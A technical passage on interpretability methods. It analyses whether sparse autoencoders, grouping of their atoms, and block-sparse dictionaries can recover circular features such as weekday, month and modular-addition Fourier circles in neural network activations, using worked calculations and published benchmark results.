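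Bhalla and colleagues' objection therefore applies to capture and coarse tiling, but not to a circle covered by many atoms. Michaud and colleagues found that few atoms in SAEs from real networks have almost identical neighbours. However, the method needs a cosine similarity of only 0.5, and they also found that nearest neighbours were far more similar than random directions would be.

A circle that doesn't lie around zero is easier still. Suppose its points share a component of length h at right angles to its plane, and its radius is 1. Two atoms that point at positions an angle Δ apart then have a cosine of

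(cos Δ + h²)/(1 + h²)

With h = 1, atoms a quarter turn apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with zero if they had no shared component. The weekday circle in GPT-2 lies on a cone, so its points have such a component. This may partly explain why grouping by direction succeeded there.

Four atoms at right angles on a circle centred on zero are much harder to regroup. If an SAE uses this code for two circles in perpendicular planes, its eight atoms point both ways along four perpendicular axes. Comparing their directions cannot show which two axes belong to the same circle. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups atoms by the low-dimensional subspace they span rather than by pairwise similarity. This could recover a plane from five atoms that are 72° apart, but it would not show how to pair the four axes, because any two of them span a plane. The paper's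 pipeline also keeps only groups with an estimated rank of at least three, which would exclude a flat circle but could keep a cone.

The atoms' activity can settle the question if each circle is present on only some inputs. Suppose a circle is present on one input in a hundred, and two neighbouring atoms of its four-atom code are each active on half of the inputs where it is present and together on a quarter of them. Across all inputs, the two atoms are active together 100 times as often as they would be if they were independent, so they get a strong positive coupling.

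If the circle is always present, as in a modular-addition network, this signal disappears. Each of the two atoms is active on about half of all residues, and both are active on about a quarter, the same share as for two independent atoms. But opposite atoms are never active together, so the Ising model would group the atoms into opposite pairs and return the cosine and sine as separate lines.

It might also join atoms from different circles. In the transformer that adds modulo 113, the key frequency 42 is three times the key frequency 14, so if the atoms lie along the cosine axes, the signs of the two cosines agree on only about a third of residues. The model would couple these cosine atoms with each other, but not with the sine atoms of their own circles.

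Reducing the codes to active and inactive loses the information. On a circle, a large cosine goes with a small sine, so the weights of neighbouring atoms have a correlation of about −0.15, while weights from different circles are nearly uncorrelated. Ordinary correlation would be the better choice here, although it was one of the two measures that failed on Llama.

Grouping atoms by activity is also difficult when only the nearest atom is active. Suppose a circle is present on one input in 1,000 and eight atoms share it equally, so each is active on one input in 8,000. Two independent atoms that rare would coincide on only one input in 64 million, so a sample of a million inputs can't be used to tell whether the circle's atoms exclude each other. The synthetic benchmark avoids this problem because each manifold is present on one input in twelve, and the same calculation gives about 108 chance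 coincidences in a million inputs.

| Code | Grouping by direction, threshold 0.5 | Grouping by Ising couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular atoms, always active together | fails | works if the circle is sometimes absent |
| Four atoms at right angles | fails | works if the circle is usually absent, and returns separate axes if it is always present |
| Eight atoms, two nearest active | works | works |
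| Eight atoms, only the nearest active | works | hard to detect if the circle is rare |
| One atom per residue, five circles, p = 113 | one group of 113 | one group of 113 at best |

All the rows except the last assume a circle centred on zero with no other features on the same atoms.

For the last row, suppose the five circles have equal size and each atom points at one residue. The cosine between two atoms is then highest, at 0.52, when their residues differ by 16, and next highest, at 0.48, when they differ by 22. The method used on Mistral would therefore link each residue a only to a + 16 and a − 16. Because 113 is prime, steps of 16 pass through every residue before returning to the start, so all 113 atoms would end up in one group. With a slightly higher threshold, each atom would be in a separate group.

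Rebuilding the activations from this one group returns the whole embedding, so the grouping has not separated the circles. The principal components in step 3 can separate them only if the circles differ in size. Even then, the four components that Engels and colleagues plotted would cover only two of the five circles.

The atoms' activity provides even less information, because it is the same for any ordering of the residues and so can't show their order around a circle. It would be difficult even to find that the 113 atoms form one group. Two independent atoms this rare would be active together on only one input in 12,769, and the embedding has just 113 inputs, so two atoms that never coincide could easily be unrelated.

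Neither method can recover the five circles, because each residue atom is a sum of one point from every circle. Recovering the circles would require splitting each atom into those five points, but grouping only assigns whole atoms.

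## Do dictionaries made of planes recover circles?

If the dictionary's units were planes from the start, there would be no need to regroup atoms. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues propose a dictionary of this kind, the *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF). Each unit is a *block*, a small subspace that switches on or off as a whole. An active block can produce any point in its subspace, and using more of its coordinates doesn't count against sparsity.

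### From atoms to blocks

A BSF has G blocks of b directions each and rebuilds an activation vector as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G·D_G

The rows of the matrix D_g are the directions of block g, and z_g is a list of b coordinates, which can be positive or negative. Fel and colleagues derive the training objective from a model of the data. They assume that each block is active independently with probability π, that its point is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the network adds noise with variance σ². The most probable code is then the one that minimises

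½‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

A block for a rare feature therefore has to reduce the error by more before it is worth switching on.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow in practice, so Fel and colleagues test three approximations.

- The *Vanilla* BSF computes all coordinates with a linear encoder, keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖ and sets the others to zero.
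- The *Grassmannian* BSF uses the same selection rule, but the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1. The encoder reuses them, so z_g is the projection of x onto the block, times a scale factor shared by all blocks.
- The *Group Lasso* BSF multiplies z_g by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), which shortens every block by θ and removes those shorter than θ. Its loss adds a penalty on the sum of the norms.

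All three select blocks by norm alone. Rotating the axes inside a block changes its coordinates but not its norm, so the selection doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

The idea is older than interpretability research. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, penalises the norms of groups of coefficients. In a 2012 model of natural movies, Cadieu and Olshausen gave each feature an amplitude and a phase, and only the amplitudes had to be sparse, which is how a two-dimensional block works in polar coordinates. A BSF keeps both the amplitude and the phase, whereas the subspaces that Hyvärinen and Hoyer learned from photographs kept only the amplitude.

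### One block on one circle

Suppose a block spans the plane of a circle of radius 1, with its directions along the cosine and sine axes. Residue 5 modulo 7 then has coordinates (−0.223, −0.975) and residue 2 has (−0.223, 0.975). Both have norm 1, which shows that the circle is present, and their angles identify the residues. Turning the block's axes by 30° changes the coordinates of residue 5 to (−0.680, −0.733) but leaves its norm and the rebuilt point unchanged.

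The incentive to tile the circle also disappears. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the norm, one block with two directions reaches a loss of 0.0975. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approaches this loss only as the number of atoms grows without limit. Adding blocks can't lower the loss further, because the norms of several contributions add up to at least the norm of their sum.

This loss does not discourage tiling, however, because two blocks that span the same plane could share the circle without increasing the loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar dictionary, SASA, with a penalty that does discourage tiling. For each block, SASA penalises the sum of the singular values of the combined encoder-decoder map, so each additional block in use adds to the penalty. When one block is active at a time and the penalty weight is below 0.5,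 the paper's theorem implies that every optimal solution for a circle of radius 1 assigns almost all its points to a single block, which spans the plane. For a penalty weight of 0.1, direct calculation gives a loss of 0.19 for one block and 0.33 for two blocks that each take two opposite quarters of the circle. The theorem covers only a single feature on its own, and the paper does not resolve the case of mixtures.

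### The 128-manifold benchmark

Fel and colleagues tested the BSFs on the synthetic data on which their SAE averaged 0.53, with four of the 128 manifolds present in each data point. For each manifold, they picked the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the manifold's variance that block alone reconstructed. The three BSFs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 achievable with the true subspaces. They ran every method with the best settings found in a search.

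Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, rebuilt the benchmark with 256 four-dimensional blocks. The Vanilla BSF averaged 0.968, Group Lasso 0.933 and Grassmannian 0.868. Only ten of the manifolds are circles, so these averages are weak evidence of how well circles were recovered. Even with the highest average, the ten circles could have averaged as low as 0.59 if they accounted for the entire shortfall from 1.

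Chang and Krutsylo's own method, a Vanilla BSF trained with labels, does give a result for circles. It averaged 0.982 on this benchmark, and every manifold's assigned block, including those for all ten circles, scored above 0.90 in every run. The labels identified which manifolds were present in each training point, and the loss used their true contributions. The result therefore shows that a block can represent a circle in a crowded mixture, but not that training would find the circle without this information.

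On photographs labeled with object outlines, a single block could rebuild 21% of the difference between an object and its background without guidance and 43% with it. Guidance lowered total explained variance from 80% to 77%.

Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested the Grassmannian BSF, using 256 three-dimensional blocks with four active at a time. Its average recovery was 0.77 both when the manifolds appeared independently and when some tended to appear together. The best grouping of SAE atoms scored 0.65 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. The SAE's raw atoms scored 0.36, but that comparison favours blocks by design, because a single atom covers at most one of a circle's two equal axes and so can't score above 0.5 on a circle.

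The 0.77 is well below what Fel and colleagues reported. Block size and tuning probably explain some of the gap, since Chang and Krutsylo's result for the Grassmannian version falls between the two. But three dimensions should have been enough, because none of the manifolds needs more.

### Blocks that share a manifold

Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed. A single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus, but recovery of the other shapes varied with the seed. By elimination, these other shapes include circles, disks and Swiss rolls. Still, every manifold had at least one run in which a single block recovered it.

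Manifolds needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight to reach a score of 0.8. Varying the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't prevent splitting. Allowing more blocks to be active at once made splitting worse, and with eight active, every manifold split.

When two blocks shared a manifold, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. On a circle, each block would then hold one axis. If only the block with the larger coordinate is active, direct calculation gives a score of 0.41 for each block and 0.82 for the two together, just above the threshold. A circle could therefore count as recovered by two blocks even though the dictionary had separated its cosine from its sine.

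Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same manifold at about the third pass over the data. Their subspaces became more alike, then less alike. The researchers suggest that each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

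Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, changes how the BSF selects blocks for each input.

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. Skip a block if its subspace overlaps with that of an already accepted block by more than 0.1, and record a win for the accepted block. Otherwise accept it.
3. Stop when k blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other permanently.

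The tournament starts after about 16 passes over the data, once the blocks have begun to specialise. From then on, two blocks that share a manifold cannot be active together, so each has to learn to rebuild the whole manifold, which makes them more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, one of them wins. On the dataset where manifolds tended to appear together, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%.

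Block size is a separate problem. A circle leaves one dimension of a three-dimensional block unused, and other features can occupy spare dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three line segments share one block. They tried a dictionary with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks, hoping that training would assign each manifold to a block of the right size. Larger blocks were selected too often because they tend to have larger norms. Dividing the norm by the square root of the block size favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead, and two other rules also failed. The correct assignment would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training didn't reach it because moving a manifold to another block initially increases the loss.

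### Other units larger than a line

Fel and colleagues also ran their benchmark on two other dictionaries with multidimensional units. SMixAE gives each unit a few coordinates, but its encoder suppresses negative values at an intermediate step. It scored 0.71. Its score rose to 0.85 after they allowed values of either sign and selected units by norm for each input.

A *mixture of factor analysers*, which describes the activations as a collection of regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, scored 0.38. It assumes that each activation comes from a single region, and when the region is uncertain, it averages several. Averaging points on four separate circles cannot reproduce an activation that is the sum of points from all four. When Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but added their contributions instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88, so the mixture had learned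 useful subspaces but combined them incorrectly. They attribute the same limitation to SpaDE, a dictionary from *Projecting Assumptions*, but give no score for it.

### Curves and months in trained networks

Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation in DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, to a fixed accuracy. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to list which blocks are active. By direct calculation, listing 4 active blocks out of 256 takes 27 bits, while listing the corresponding 8 directions out of 512 takes 57. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

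A more direct test used the vision network InceptionV1, where individual neurons and SAE atoms each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations. One 16-dimensional block was active for every orientation. As the curve turned through 360°, a wave that repeated once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance in the block's output, one that repeated twice for 18%, and one that repeated three times for 12%. In a control that replaced the higher waves with random noise, each higher wave accounted for less than 0.1%. The block therefore contained several Fourier circles for the same variable, much like the embedding of a modular-addition network.

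Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate atoms are an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. The waves don't settle this, because narrowly tuned neurons would produce similar ones. If each neuron had a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of 20°, the first four waves would, by direct calculation, carry 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variance, close to the 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% in the network's raw response. Narrowly tuned neurons and a set of circles can be two descriptions of the same activations, and the block's output doesn't show which description the later layers use.

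*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that one SASA block in the language model Mistral 7B kept the months in a complete ring in calendar order. Removing that block's subspace from the activations lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in prompts that called for one. This shows that the model relies on the subspace to produce a month, but not that position on the ring determines which month it produces.

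The GPT-2 results show a benefit and a risk of larger blocks. A simple classifier could identify the member of a category (which weekday, for example) with 86% accuracy from one six-dimensional block, but only 69% from up to six atoms of the best SAE. However, one of these blocks responded to days, months, years and seasons together, and separating them took further analysis because they occupied different regions of the block. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, preserving 98.7% of the model's performance compared with at least 99.6% for the SAEs.

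### Circles that never switch off

No published study seems to have trained a block dictionary on a modular-addition network, but we can calculate which solutions would have a lower loss. We again use the example of the embedding modulo 113, which has five circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes.

The natural choice is five two-dimensional blocks, all active. One block per frequency reconstructs the embedding exactly, but so does any other division of the ten-dimensional space into five perpendicular planes, because the five projections always add up to the original vector. When every block is active, selection has no effect, and the BSF becomes an ordinary linear autoencoder. It can find the ten-dimensional space, but training doesn't favor the frequency planes within it. SASA's penalty doesn't help, because it is the same for all these divisions.

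If the BSF is limited to fewer blocks than there are circles, selection by norm favours the wrong planes. A frequency plane has norm 1 for every residue, so leaving it out always adds an error of 1. In any other division into perpendicular planes, each block's squared norm averages 1 but can vary between residues, and the BSF can leave out whichever block is smallest for each residue. The table shows this for the two circles at frequencies 14 and 35.

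| Contents of the two blocks | Norm of each block | Mean squared error with one active block | Average sum of norms with both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circle in each | always 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Both cosines in one, both sines in the other | between 0 and 1.41 | 0.60 | 1.92 |

The Group Lasso BSF penalises the sum in the last column. The frequency planes have the highest penalty of all perpendicular divisions because, for a fixed average squared norm, the average norm is largest when the norm is constant.

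A larger dictionary can act as a lookup table, as it can for an SAE. Suppose we divide the 113 residues into pairs, with one left over, and give each pair a two-dimensional block that contains both of its vectors. A residue's projection onto its own block has the full length of 2.24, and its projection onto any other block is shorter. Selecting blocks by norm therefore picks the right one, and 57 blocks rebuild the entire embedding with one active at a time. The sum of norms is 2.24, compared with 5 for one block per frequency.

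Larger blocks avoid this by merging the circles. A single ten-dimensional block could hold all five, as the curve block in InceptionV1 held several waves. This agrees with the statistical definition of Engels and colleagues, under which the five circles are one feature. However, a researcher would still need a Fourier transform over labelled residues to separate the frequencies. Using one block per frequency requires knowing how many frequencies the network uses. A researcher can find the number of blocks from the rank of the weight matrices, as in the networks of *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, but not their orientation.

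Tournament Top-K wouldn't correct the orientation either. It acts on blocks that overlap, and the wrong planes can be exactly perpendicular.

The difficulty comes from the data more than from the shape of the blocks. In the synthetic benchmark, each manifold is present in one data point in 32, so a block that matches a single manifold can stay off most of the time. In modular addition, every circle is present in every input, which violates the BSF assumption that only a few features are present at once. A failure on modular addition would therefore be weak evidence about how well blocks recover a weekday circle that appears only in some text.

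A different training term, a penalty on changes in a block's norm between residues, could favour the frequency planes, because their norm is constant and the penalty would be zero. Cadieu and Olshausen's movie model makes a similar assumption, that amplitudes change slowly from one frame to the next. On ordinary text, though, the term would also penalise blocks for switching on and off, which they have to do when features are sparse.
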